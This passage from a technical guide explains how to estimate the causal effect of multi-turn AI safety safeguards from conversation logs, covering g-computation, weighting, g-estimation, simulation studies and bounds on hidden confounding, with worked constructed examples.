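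For a cross-fitted doubly robust estimator, the usual alternative to the bootstrap is to calculate the standard error from each conversation's term in the augmented IPW formula. The analyst subtracts the overall estimate from each term and adds up the results for each user. The analyst then squares the user totals, sums the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of conversations. This takes seconds, whereas 500 bootstrap copies of an analysis that already repeats its random split 100 times would require at least 50,000 fits of each model. The method relies on both models being accurate enough that the product of their errors is small compared with the standard error.

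## Safeguards that switch on during a conversation

The methods so far treat the safeguard as a single decision per conversation. Many safeguards make a new decision at every message, and an early decision can affect later ones. A user who gets a careful answer to a first worrying message may drop the subject, so the safeguard does not activate again. Another user may push harder and trigger it repeatedly. The log can therefore show the most activations in the conversations where the safeguard worked least well.

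The risk signal, meaning whatever the system uses to judge how dangerous a conversation has become, is hard to adjust for. At the second message it is a confounder, but it is also partly a result of what the safeguard did at the first message. The rule to adjust for confounders therefore conflicts with the rule not to adjust for anything the safeguard can change. Epidemiologists call this time-varying confounding. Zivich and colleagues explain that adjusting for such a variable blocks part of the effect of earlier treatment, while ignoring it leaves later treatment confounded.

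### OpenAI's context-tracking safeguard

In an update announced in May 2026, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to become more cautious as signs of suicide, self-harm or intent to harm others build up. ChatGPT may refuse a request that looks ordinary by itself, or offer a safer alternative, if earlier messages showed distress. The safety summaries carry that context into later conversations.

In long single conversations, the update improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. These figures come from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations, so they don't measure how much harm the update prevented among real users.

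Measuring that from logs would be difficult. Caution is part of the model's behaviour, so the logs may have no field that records it as on or off. A safety summary is easier to treat as an exposure, but OpenAI keeps summaries only for a limited time. Once they are deleted, the analyst has neither the exposure nor the best record of why it occurred. Errors in the summaries, which scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, matter less here because the analyst needs to adjust for the signal the system acted on, even if that signal was wrong.

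### A two-turn example

Suppose a second constructed log contains 100,000 two-turn conversations, and harmful outputs can occur only at turn 2. At turn 1, the system switches the safeguard on in a randomly chosen half of the conversations. The user then escalates in 20% of the conversations where the safeguard was on and 40% of those where it was off. At turn 2, the system switches the safeguard on in 80% of the escalated conversations and 20% of the others, and the safeguard halves the rate of harmful outputs in both groups.

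| Turn 1 | User escalates | Turn 2 | Conversations | Harmful outputs | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On | Yes | On | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| On | Yes | Off | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| On | No | On | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| On | No | Off | 32,000 | 320 | 1% |
| Off | Yes | On | 16,000 | 800 | 5% |
| Off | Yes | Off | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| Off | No | On | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Off | No | Off | 24,000 | 240 | 1% |

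The true rates follow from the rules that generated the log:

Always on: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%

Never on: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%

Keeping the safeguard on throughout therefore prevents 3.2 harmful outputs per 100 conversations, a 70% reduction. Three ordinary analyses of the same log give very different estimates.

| Comparison | Safeguard on | Safeguard off | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
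| Truth: always on against never on | 1.40% | 4.60% | −3.20 |
| On at both turns against off at both, unadjusted | 2.75% | 2.29% | +0.46 |
| The same, adjusted for escalation | 1.85% | 3.70% | −1.85 |
| On at turn 1 against off at turn 1 | 1.92% | 2.94% | −1.02 |

The safeguard looks harmful in the unadjusted comparison because users escalated in half of the conversations where it was on at both turns, but in only 14% of those where it was off at both.

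Adjusting for escalation removes that distortion, and the analysis correctly finds that the safeguard halves harm at turn 2. But the adjustment assigns both groups the same share of escalated conversations, 30%, so the estimate omits the benefit of preventing escalation at turn 1. The error could be worse in a real log, because users who escalate despite the safeguard are probably more determined than those who escalate without it. Comparing escalated conversations could therefore also make the first-turn safeguard look ineffective or harmful.

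The last comparison is unbiased, since the system assigned turn 1 at random, but it measures a different effect, that of switching the safeguard on at turn 1 and then letting the system decide as usual. The system later turned the safeguard on in 44% of the conversations that had started without it and 32% of those that had started with it, which narrows the gap. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) makes the general point for experiments with chatbots. Random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a chatbot, but the user and the chatbot jointly produce the rest of the conversation. In the paper's example, a therapist calms a chatbot instructed to be rude, while an internet troll provokes it further, so two people in the same condition have very different conversations.

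### Why replaying conversations is not enough

A developer might try to avoid these problems by generating new replies, with the safeguard on, to stored conversations that ran without it. In the example, users escalated in 40% of the conversations that started without the safeguard. Replaying their second messages with the safeguard on would give a rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 2.3%, a reduction of 2.3 points from 4.6%. The replay misses the 0.9 points that come from escalations the safeguard would have prevented. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which edits a model's earlier replies and reruns the rest of the conversation, acknowledges that a real user might have written something else after a different reply.

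Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, distinguishes the effect of changing models on a fixed set of prompts from the effect on the prompts that each model leads its users to write. The two effects can have opposite signs. In one of Li's examples, two models both succeed at 90% of routine writing tasks, but the newer one succeeds at 70% of difficult tasks and the older one at 30%. Because the newer model gives better replies, users bring it a larger share of difficult tasks, and its overall success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the older model. Similarly, a safeguard that made users more willing to disclose distress could raise the overall rate of harm even if it made replies to every kind of prompt safer.

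### Sequential g-computation

G-computation can handle a series of decisions by working backwards from the last. For the always-on plan in the example:

1. Model harm at turn 2 using the safeguard's state at both turns and whether the user escalated.
2. Predict harm for every conversation with the safeguard on at both turns. The prediction is 5% after escalation and 0.5% otherwise.
3. Model these predictions using only what the system knew at turn 1, including whether the safeguard was on.
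4. Predict again with the safeguard on at turn 1, and average over all conversations.

With no other features in the log, the third step averages the predictions among conversations exposed at turn 1. Users escalated in 20% of these, so the average is 1.4%. Repeating the procedure with the safeguard off gives predictions of 10% and 1%, which average to 4.6% among conversations unexposed at turn 1. The method uses escalation to predict harm, then averages over it separately for each first-turn exposure, so the estimate includes the benefit of preventing escalation.

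This version, called iterated g-computation, needs only one outcome model per turn for each plan. The older version simulates whole histories forward, so it needs a model for every feature that changes over time. For a deployment log, this could mean modelling how the topic, tone and risk score of a user's messages respond to each reply.

The analyst can fit each model to all the conversations or only to those that have followed the plan so far. In the example, the second option gives a standard error of about 0.21 points for the difference between always on and never on. Pooling conversations with different first-turn exposures reduces it to 0.17. But full pooling assumes that the first-turn safeguard affects harm only through escalation, which would be false if users who escalated despite the safeguard were more determined than those who escalated without it.

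Zivich and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in simulations with three treatment decisions, using 5,000 datasets at each of five sample sizes. Sandwich intervals had coverage of 93–95% when the models used everyone. When the models used only people who had followed the plan, coverage in the smallest samples fell to the 91% mentioned earlier. From 1,000 people upwards, coverage was close to 95% for both versions. These results are encouraging, but the outcome was common, since the simulation's equations imply that it would occur in about 38% of people if everyone were always treated and 11% if nobody were.

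This analysis requires that, at every turn, the log records every confounder and overlap holds. To make it possible, a developer should store the risk score and the safeguard's state at each turn, along with their order.

### Multiplying weights turn by turn

The alternative is to weight each conversation by one over the probability of its whole sequence of exposures. That probability is the product of the probabilities at each turn. A conversation with the safeguard on at both turns has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 if the user escalated and 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 otherwise.

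Always on: 400 × 2.5 + 40 × 10 = 1,400 harmful outputs per 100,000

Never on: 400 × 10 + 240 × 2.5 = 4,600 harmful outputs per 100,000

These are again the true rates, 1.4% and 4.6%. With two turns there are only four sequences, so the analyst can estimate a rate for each. With ten turns there are 1,024, too many to estimate separately, so analysts fit a marginal structural model, which describes the average potential outcome as a simple function of the sequence, such as the number of turns with the safeguard on. The model is "marginal" because it leaves out features such as escalation, which the weights have already adjusted for.

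The weights can grow very fast as conversations continue. The table shows them for two kinds of conversation in which the safeguard keeps following the turn-2 rule, and for a fixed plan in a log where a coin toss decides every turn.

| Turns | User never escalates, safeguard always on | Coin toss at every turn | Safeguard on only after escalation from turn 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
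| 5 | 1,250 | 32 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 million | 1,024 | 14.9 |

Of 100,000 ten-turn conversations in which the user never escalated, probably none would have the safeguard on throughout. Even if a coin toss decided whether the safeguard was on at each turn, only about 98 conversations would follow any particular sequence of on and off settings.

Given the last column, it may be better to compare conversational policies than fixed sequences. Fresh and Shin describe a conversational policy as a set of rules that choose each reply from the conversation so far. In the two-turn log, switching the safeguard on at turn 1 and then only after escalation would give a harmful-output rate of 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. Keeping it on for everyone would lower this to 1.4%, preventing one more harmful output for every 200 calm conversations it covered at turn 2. The log provides much more evidence about policies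 that resemble the system's own rule, and a developer is more likely to choose one of those.

### How weighting compares with g-estimation

A third method, g-estimation, also works backwards but subtracts effects instead of averaging predictions. In the example, the analyst first estimates that the turn-2 safeguard lowers the harm rate by 5 percentage points after escalation and 0.5 points otherwise. Adding these reductions back for the conversations that had the turn-2 safeguard gives harm rates without it of 2.8% for conversations exposed at turn 1 and 4.6% for the rest, so the turn-1 effect is −1.8 points. After exposure at turn 1, the turn-2 effect averages −1.4 points, so the total effect is −3.2 points, which is correct.

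G-estimation avoids dividing by small probabilities. It uses the difference between a unit's actual exposure and the exposure predicted from its history, so units whose exposure was nearly certain have little influence on the estimate. In *Living forwards or understanding backwards?*, Liang, Türkmen and colleagues (2026) compared G-estimation with weighting in 1,000 simulated datasets of 5,000 people, each with three measurements of how consistently they took a drug. In these simulations, feedback means that taking the drug changed a health measure that affected later use.

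| Measure | Strong feedback | No feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coverage: weighting, ordinary regression standard errors | 28–80% | 56–80% |
| Coverage: weighting, sandwich standard errors | 85–97% | 95–98% |
| Coverage: efficient g-estimation | 94–96% | 94–96% |
| Median effective sample size at the third measurement | 246 | 1,126 |
| Share of total weight held by the top 1% of people | 28% | 13% |

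With strong feedback, weighting reduced the effective sample size from 5,000 people to about 246. Confidence intervals based on sandwich standard errors had their lowest coverage, 85%, for the effect of the first period on the final outcome, because the weighted estimates were biased and their standard errors were too small. The weighted estimates' typical error for this effect was also more than six times that of g-estimation. This is a concern for safeguards because analysts of long conversations most want to measure the benefit of early intervention.

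The comparison somewhat favoured g-estimation. Exposure was continuous, which tends to produce more extreme weights than an on-or-off safeguard. The simulated drug also had the same effect on everyone at a given time, as the g-estimation model assumed. Making that assumption in the two-turn example would give a total effect of −3.09 points instead of −3.20, because the safeguard prevents more harm after escalation. This small error could be larger elsewhere.

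Liang and colleagues also analysed 13,285 statin users, and their results show that a large effective sample size is not enough to establish that the weights are sound. Weights that balanced the recorded features exactly left an effective sample size of 7,493 at the third measurement, while looser weights left 10,060. But at the first measurement, full adherence was estimated to lower cholesterol by 13–17% more than no adherence with the exact weights, and by 21–25% more with the looser weights (95% intervals). The looser weights had left a correlation of 0.17 between adherence and follow-up time, above the usual limit of 0.1. An analyst should therefore check balance at every turn of the conversation, as well as the size of the weights.

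More turns do not necessarily make an estimate more precise, whichever method the analyst uses. Li studied a simple model in which each prompt is sensitive to the last reply and each reply to the last prompt. If the product of these two sensitivities is below one, the variance of the estimated difference between two models shrinks as conversations get longer. If the product is one, the variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, and if it is above one, the variance grows exponentially. Because turns depend on each other, a bootstrap should not resample them separately.

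### When the user leaves

A safeguard can also end the conversation if a refusal makes the user give up. This prevents later harmful outputs in that conversation, but a developer would not want to count the user's leaving as a success. D'Alessio, Neuroth and colleagues (2026), in *Novel g-computation algorithms for time-varying actions with recurrent and semi-competing events*, address the same problem in medicine, where a treatment could prevent high blood pressure by killing patients. They estimate the effects on both outcomes together. Their iterated method works backward through time, and at each step it sets the predicted probability of death to 1 for anyone who has died. Someone analyzing a log could treat users who have left the same way, then report the effects on harm and on leaving side by side.

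D'Alessio and colleagues tested two shortcuts in 2,000 simulated datasets at each sample size. The first shortcut used only the first of three treatment decisions. Its intervals for the non-fatal outcome contained the true value in 52% of datasets with 500 people and 2% of datasets with 2,000, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate. The second shortcut treated people who died as if they had dropped out of the study, and its intervals contained the true value in 92% of datasets with 500 people and 83% with 2,000. The full methods stayed at 94–95%. About 13% of the simulated people died, and the second shortcut would probably do worse in a log where refusals end a larger share of conversations than that.

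## Measuring bias and coverage in simulations

A real log gives an analyst one estimate and one interval, and the analyst cannot tell from the log whether the interval contains the true effect. Bias and coverage are properties of the analysis across many logs. To measure them, the analyst has to simulate many logs with a known effect and run the whole analysis on each one.

### Building the simulation

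Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, advise settling five things in advance: the aims, the rules that generate the data, the estimand, the methods to test and the measures of performance. For a safeguard, the work could then go like this:

1. Write rules that generate a log like the real one, with the same mix of conversations, chances of exposure and rates of harm. Include whatever makes the real log difficult, such as heavy users or a judge that makes mistakes.
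2. Work out the true effect from the rules.
3. Generate a log, and give the analysis only the columns that the real log has.
4. Run the full analysis, including any choice of features, and store the estimate, its standard error and its interval.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least a thousand times.

According to *Monte Carlo Integration in Simple and Complex Simulation Designs* (2024), the true value should ideally be calculated directly from the rules, as it is in the constructed log. If the rules involve a continuous risk score, there may be no simple formula, and the analyst can average over a very large simulated population instead. Averaging the simulation's probabilities of harm is more precise than drawing harmful outputs at random and counting them. With 10 million conversations from the constructed log's source, the standard error of the "true" effect would be about 0.004 points with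 counting and 0.0005 with averaging.

The true value must also be the same quantity as the estimates. *A Plasmode Benchmark Can Refute but Cannot Certify* (Karim, 2026) gives an example in which the rules used a log odds ratio of 0.69, which corresponded to a difference in rates of 0.13. Comparing estimated differences in rates with 0.69 would make a sound method look heavily biased.

### What to record

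Alongside bias and coverage, the analyst should record a third measure:

standard error ratio = typical estimated standard error / standard deviation of the estimates

The standard deviation measures how much the estimates vary from log to log, so a ratio below 1 means that the analysis understates its uncertainty.

Bias and coverage measured from a finite number of simulated logs vary by chance, and the Monte Carlo standard error is the typical size of that variation. For N logs, the standard error of the bias is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by √N, and the standard error of a coverage c is √(c(1 − c)/N). With 1,000 logs and a true coverage of 95%, the standard error of the coverage is 0.7 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 94% could be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points takes 1,900 logs. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical statistics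 articles with simulations and found that 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard error.

When there is little bias, the standard error ratio often explains poor coverage. Ren, Cislo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing g-computation, propensity score-based weighting, and targeted maximum likelihood estimation*, drew 3,000 samples of 200 people from a simulated population. The table shows their results for a yes-or-no outcome in a scenario where adjusting for the recorded features could remove most of the confounding. The true log odds ratio was 1.17. The ratios in the third column are calculated from the interval widths and errors in the paper.

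| Method | Bias | Standard error ratio | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| G-computation | 0.01 | 0.97 | 93% |
| Overlap weights | 0.04 | 0.82 | 89% |
| IPW for the average effect | 0.00 | 0.71 | 85% |
| IPW for the effect on the exposed | −0.03 | 0.61 | 77% |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 0.02 | 1.13 | 97% |

IPW for the average effect had no measurable bias, but its intervals missed the true effect three times as often as they should have. The intervals were about as wide as those from the unadjusted analysis, although the weighted estimates varied more. The software probably used ordinary regression standard errors, which ignore the extra variation from unequal weights. These results are a reason to avoid those standard errors, but they are little evidence against weighting itself.

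### How bias ruins coverage

Suppose the estimates follow a normal distribution and the standard errors are exactly right, but the estimates are off by b standard errors on average. A 95% interval then contains the true effect with probability

Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Coverage is 83% for a bias of one standard error, 48% for two and 15% for three.

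Standard errors shrink as a log grows, but the bias from a wrong model or a missing confounder usually does not. In the altered log, where the safeguard has no effect on low-risk conversations, the logistic model without an interaction estimates an effect of −0.54 points when the truth is −0.50. With 100,000 conversations, the standard error is 0.08 points, so the bias is half a standard error and coverage is about 92%, a shortfall few people would notice. With a million conversations, the same bias is 1.6 standard errors and coverage falls to 63%. With 10 million, fewer than one interval in a thousand contains the true effect.

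Morris and colleagues note that coverage avoids this decline only if the bias shrinks at least as fast as the standard error, so they recommend simulating several sample sizes. A developer with 10 million conversations may find it too slow to simulate logs of that size, but coverage measured on logs of 100,000 would be far too high. It is safer to take the bias from the smaller logs, divide it by the standard error expected at full size and put the result into the formula.

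When coverage is poor, two further measures help find the cause. Morris and colleagues propose bias-eliminated coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the average estimate instead of the true effect. If it is close to 95%, the intervals have the right width and bias is causing the poor coverage. Nance and Balzer (2023) describe oracle coverage in *The Causal Roadmap and simulation studies to inform the Statistical Analysis Plan*. This measure keeps the true effect but builds each interval from the actual standard deviation of the estimates. If it is close to 95%, the estimated standard errors are the cause.

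Coverage can also be good because two errors cancel. Morris and colleagues simulated 1,600 trials of 500 patients each and analysed them with a survival model that wrongly assumed a constant risk over time. The estimates were biased by about 10% of the true effect, but coverage was 96% because the estimated standard errors were 11.5% too large. In a much larger trial, the wide intervals would no longer have made up for the bias.

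### Four estimators in 81 scenarios

Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues wanted to write a handbook for choosing an estimator, so their simulations are broader than most. They compared g-computation, normalised IPW, targeted maximum likelihood and full matching, which sorts everyone into small sets that each contain exposed and unexposed people with similar propensity scores. Each simulated person had two features, one that raised the risk of the outcome and one that lowered it.

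The first 45 scenarios combined five degrees of overlap, from 20% to 80%, with three effect sizes and samples of 100, 500 and 1,000 people. Half of the people were exposed, and the outcome was common. For the average effect (ATE), bias was low when overlap was above 50% and rose quickly below that. But with the strongest effect, G-computation was already biased at 65% overlap, and its coverage was worst in the largest samples. Matching had less bias than the other methods when overlap was poor, but its estimates varied so much that its total error was the largest.

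G-computation had the least bias for the effect on the exposed (ATT), and in the larger samples its coverage stayed good even at 20% overlap. The coverage of the other three methods got worse quickly once overlap fell below 50%.

The next 36 scenarios all had 60% overlap and a moderate effect. They differed in the exposed share (25%, 50% or 75%), the frequency of the outcome (from about 3–7% to 20–40%) and the sample size (this time up to 10,000).

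| People | Average effect (ATE) | Effect on the exposed (ATT) |
|---:|---|---|
| 100 | Coverage below 95% for every method | Targeted maximum likelihood best for rare outcomes with at least half exposed; otherwise g-computation |
| 500–1,000 | IPW and targeted maximum likelihood had coverage closest to 95% | G-computation had the smallest bias and error |
| 10,000 | G-computation biased, with poor coverage when 25% were exposed; the others sound | All four sound |

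The researchers ran each of these 36 scenarios 610 times to estimate bias precisely. The Monte Carlo error for coverage is about 0.9 percentage points, so small differences in coverage between the methods mean little. The failure of g-computation in samples of 10,000 is more important, because a sound method should perform best at that sample size.

### A jump that the outcome model could not fit

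In their discussion, Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues describe g-computation for the average effect as biased and overly precise when overlap is low. Their outcome model was also misspecified. The simulated treatment worked only for people with a propensity of at least one half, and the model included the right features but could not represent this jump. They nevertheless regard all their models as correctly specified, which would leave low overlap as the only possible problem.

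This would explain why the ATE estimates got worse and the ATT estimates did not. For the ATT, the model has to predict only what would have happened to the exposed without treatment. Untreated outcomes followed the model's form, and because the model included interactions between treatment and both features, it could fit them separately from treated outcomes. The ATE also requires predictions of how the unexposed would have fared under treatment, and these come from the part of the model that missed the jump. When only 25% are exposed, three-quarters of the outcomes under treatment have to be predicted this way.

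To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a log has four equally common risk levels, and 10% of outputs are harmful at every level without the safeguard. The safeguard halves that rate at the top level and has no effect at the other three. The last column shows the rates from a logistic regression that treats the risk level as a number from 1 to 4.

| Risk level | Chance of exposure | True rate, safeguard on | Fitted rate, safeguard on |
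|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Average | | 8.75% | 9.10% |

The true average effect is −1.25 points, but this model gives −0.90, and a larger log would not close the gap. The model's estimate of the effect on exposed conversations, −3.16 points, is correct. If the analyst uses a separate rate for each level, the average effect is also correct with the same overlap, so the bias comes from the wrong model. Overlap still matters because the fitted curve mostly follows the top level, where most of the exposed conversations are.

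Karim found something similar in simulated data where overlap was good. When the outcome model left out an interaction and a curved relationship, the typical error of g-computation rose from 0.013 to 0.028, while that of targeted maximum likelihood stayed at about 0.015. Settling the question for the handbook would require rerunning its scenarios with a term for the jump in the outcome model. Until then, its ranking for the ATE should carry little weight. A jump is quite plausible for a safeguard, though, because an instruction to refuse dangerous requests may have no effect on ordinary ones.

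### Rare outcomes and discarded runs

The rarest outcomes in the handbook, at about 3–7%, are far more common than many harmful outputs. The constructed log's exposed low-risk group has nine harmful outputs, so that part of the analysis is more like the handbook's samples of 100 people than its samples of 10,000.

The runs that Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues excluded because one of the groups had no events also came from those samples of 100. Discarding such runs can distort the results for the rest. In a log a tenth the size of the constructed one, as noted earlier, the exposed low-risk group would have no harmful outputs about 41% of the time. Discarding those logs from a simulation would by itself make the estimator look biased, because the group's average rate in the remaining logs would be 0.17% instead of 0.1%, and the safeguard would seem to cut low-risk harm by 16% instead of 50%.

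In *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) reviewed 482 simulation studies and found that only 23% mentioned whether any runs had failed. They describe how the widely used rule that a logistic regression needs ten events per variable came from a simulation whose findings depended on how failed runs were handled. They recommend always reporting the number of failures, even if it is zero. If a method fails on the hardest datasets and researchers drop those datasets for that method only, it can look better than a method that produced an answer every time.

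If a model failed on a real log, an analyst would merge some topics or switch to a penalised model. The most useful simulation therefore tests the whole procedure, including this fallback, and counts every run.

### Reusing the real log

Data simulated from simple rules is tidier than data from real users. Plasmode simulation avoids part of this problem by sampling conversations and their recorded features from the real log, then generating new outcomes with a chosen effect. This preserves the real correlations and rare combinations among the features, and the analyst still knows the true effect.

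Nance and Balzer recommend using a version of this simulation to choose an estimator before the main analysis. Because the simulation replaces the real outcomes, the analyst can compare methods without seeing what estimate of the real effect each would give. A developer evaluating its own safeguard could use the simulation to commit to an analysis in advance and show that it did not pick the method with the most favorable result.

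Nance and Balzer suggest resampling the treatment from the real data together with the features. Shaw, Gruber and colleagues (2025) showed in *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* that this can make sound estimators look biased. Each time a conversation appears in a simulated log, it has the same exposure as in the real log. Its chance of exposure is therefore 0 or 1, so overlap fails even if it held in the real system.

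Among conversations with similar propensities, those that the safeguard covered may by chance be slightly riskier than the rest. Over many fresh logs, such chance imbalances cancel out. Resampling the real exposures repeats the same imbalance in every simulated log, so it looks like bias. Shaw and colleagues proved that for IPW this false bias is of the same order as the standard error, however large the dataset.

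The remedy is to resample only the features and draw a new exposure for each conversation from a fitted propensity model. Shaw and colleagues compared this method with reusing the treatments, in 100,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 people with an outcome that affected 5% of them. IPW appeared to be off by 9.4% of the true effect when the simulation reused the treatments and by 0.05% when it generated new ones. The 9.4% bias equals 0.75 standard errors, which by the formula above would lower coverage to about 88%. G-computation with a correct outcome regression did equally well with both methods, so an analyst who reused the treatments would have preferred it to IPW without good reason. The problem was worse for rarer outcomes. But in simulations based on the health records of people starting treatment for depression, the coverage of IPW stayed close to 95% with both methods.

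The faulty version does more damage when the features are more detailed. Karim used records of 5,735 hospital patients with 50 features, so almost every patient was unique. With the real treatments, targeted maximum likelihood with machine learning had 29% coverage, and augmented IPW with machine learning had 58%. With newly generated treatments, both had 94%. Cross-fitting raised coverage with the real treatments only to 50% and 80%, respectively. When Karim sorted the patients into six groups, the coverage of targeted maximum likelihood rose to 95%.

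Either version would work in the constructed log, which has two risk levels, but the faulty version would fail in a log where several hundred numbers from a language model describe each conversation, because nearly every conversation would be unique. In Karim's study, simple logistic versions of the estimators kept 93–96% coverage even with the real treatments. Karim warns against treating this as reassuring, because those models were too rigid to detect that overlap had failed.

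Generating new exposures can make the test too easy if the simulation limits extreme propensities. Karim's algorithm raises any propensity below a chosen floor to that floor, and lowers any propensity too close to 1 by the same rule. With a floor of 5%, a patient with a fitted propensity of 0.3% became far more likely to receive the treatment in the simulation than in reality. Many safeguards almost never run on ordinary requests, so a developer should also try much lower floors and report the results for each.

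The formula for generating outcomes can also favour one method. In Karim's simulations, g-computation had the smallest error when its model matched the formula. An analyst should therefore generate harm in several ways, including some with jumps and interactions that none of the candidate models contains. Karim concludes that a plasmode simulation can rule out an estimator but cannot show that one is reliable, since nobody can check that the real log is no harder to estimate from than the simulated ones.

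### A plan for the constructed log

A reader can test all of this with a short program:

1. For each of 100,000 conversations, draw the risk level (high with probability 10%), then the exposure (80% if high-risk, 10% if low-risk), then whether the output is harmful, using the four rates in the original table.
2. Estimate the average effect by g-computation with a separate rate for each of the four groups. Compute the standard error by hand as in the section on confidence intervals, and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors each way.
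3. Compute the raw difference and its interval too. Its bias is known, so it serves as a check on the code.
4. Repeat for 2,000 logs and compare the results with the true effect of −0.59 points.

The analysis uses only the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in each group, so the program can draw those eight counts directly and finish within seconds. Morris and colleagues advise setting the random seed once and storing the state of the random number generator at the start of each repetition. The analyst can then recreate any log on which something went wrong.

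With 2,000 logs, the Monte Carlo error is 0.002 points for the bias of g-computation and 0.5 percentage points for its coverage. If the code is right, the measured bias should be within about 0.004 points of zero and coverage between 94% and 96%.

The next step is to break the analysis in one way at a time:

- Give the safeguard no effect on low-risk conversations, which makes the true effect −0.50, and fit the logistic model without an interaction.
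- Replace the true labels with those of a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and do not correct them.
- Group the conversations into users with 20 each. Give all of a user's conversations the same risk level and the same exposure. Multiply the probability of harm by 0.25 for half of the users and by 1.75 for the other half, then analyse the conversations as if they were independent.

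The table shows what the program should find, according to the formulas in this section and the earlier ones.

| Version | Bias (points) | Standard error ratio | Coverage, 100,000 conversations | Coverage, 1 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct analysis | 0 | 1.0 | 95% | 95% |
| Raw difference | +2.56 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Missing interaction | −0.04 | 1.0 | 92% | 63% |
| Uncorrected judge | +0.12 | 1.0 | 83% | 12% |
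| Users ignored | 0 | 0.7 | 84% | 84% |

Collecting more data makes coverage much worse when the analysis omits the interaction or leaves the judge uncorrected, but it doesn't change coverage when the analysis ignores clustering by user. The reader can then add each remedy, such as the interaction, an audit of the judge or a cluster-robust standard error, and see whether coverage returns to 95%.

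The last variation shrinks the log to 10,000 conversations. The formulas are no longer reliable at this size, because the estimates are not normally distributed when a group has two or fewer harmful outputs. Measuring coverage then means keeping every log, applying the fallback a real analysis would use when a group has no harmful outputs, and counting how often the interval contains −0.59.

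## Causes the log does not record, and comparisons with experiments

A simulated log includes only the causes of harm its author put there, but a real log may be missing a confounder. A missing confounder biases g-computation, weighting and doubly robust estimators in the same way, and the usual diagnostics do not detect it.

### Hidden intent in the constructed log

Suppose that the user intends harm in half of the 10,000 high-risk conversations and has an innocent reason for asking in the other half. The risk detector responds partly to signs of intent, but the log records only the label "high-risk". The safeguard turns on in 95% of the conversations with malicious intent and 65% of the others, and it halves the rate of harm in both groups.

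| Intent (not in the log) | Safeguard | Conversations | Expected harmful outputs | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | On | 4,750 | 427.5 | 9% |
| Malicious | Off | 250 | 45 | 18% |
| Innocent | On | 3,250 | 32.5 | 1% |
| Innocent | Off | 1,750 | 35 | 2% |
| All high-risk | On | 8,000 | 460 | 5.75% |
| All high-risk | Off | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |

An analyst sees only the last two rows, where harm is more common with the safeguard on. Malicious users account for 59% of the exposed conversations but only 12.5% of the unexposed ones. The low-risk conversations are the same as before, so g-computation and weighting both give

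0.1 × 1.75 − 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.085 percentage points

The true effect is still −0.59. The propensity scores are still 0.8 and 0.1, so overlap looks fine, and the weights still balance the recorded risk level perfectly. The 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.20, and the true effect is about 11 standard errors from the estimate. With a million conversations, the interval would run from 0.05 to 0.12, and the analyst would conclude with some confidence that the safeguard increases harm.

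Hidden intent can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If skilled attackers word their requests so that the detector misses them, they will mostly be in the unexposed conversations. Their absence lowers the rate of harmful outputs in the exposed conversations, and an analyst could mistake that for an effect of the safeguard.

### Bounding the distortion

The data cannot show whether a hidden cause exists, but an analyst can work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit that depends on two ratios. RR_EU is how many times more common the hidden cause is among exposed conversations than unexposed ones. RR_UD is how many times it multiplies the rate of harm. The hidden cause can distort the observed ratio of harm rates by at most the bounding factor

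B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

For a hidden cause that is either present or absent, the formula takes two steps to derive. If the cause is present in a share f₁ of exposed conversations and f₀ of unexposed ones, and the safeguard changes harm by the same ratio either way, the distortion is

[1 + (RR_UD − 1) × f₁] / [1 + (RR_UD − 1) × f₀]

For a given ratio of f₁ to f₀, this grows as the cause becomes more common. It is largest when every exposed conversation has the cause. Then f₁ = 1 and f₀ = 1/RR_EU, and substituting those values gives B. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the limit also holds for hidden causes with many levels, for several causes at once, and when the cause changes how well the treatment works.

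In the hidden-intent log, RR_EU is 59.4/12.5 = 4.75 and RR_UD is 18/2 = 9, so B is 3.35. The observed ratio in high-risk conversations is 5.75/4 = 1.44, and dividing it by 3.35 gives 0.43. An analyst who knew the strength of the hidden cause could therefore conclude that the safeguard cuts high-risk harm by at most 57%. The true ratio is 0.5, so the actual distortion was 2.88, below the limit of 3.35.

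When a safeguard appears to help, the analyst multiplies the observed ratio by B instead, and RR_EU measures how much more common the cause is among the unexposed. The ratio in the original constructed log was 0.5. A safeguard with no effect could produce that ratio if, for example, skilled attackers were four times as common among the unexposed conversations as among the exposed ones, and three times as likely as other users to obtain a harmful output. B would then be 12/6 = 2, which raises the ratio to 1.

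### The E-value and its critics

The E-value reduces this to one number by asking how large both ratios would have to be, if they were equal, to explain the whole effect away:

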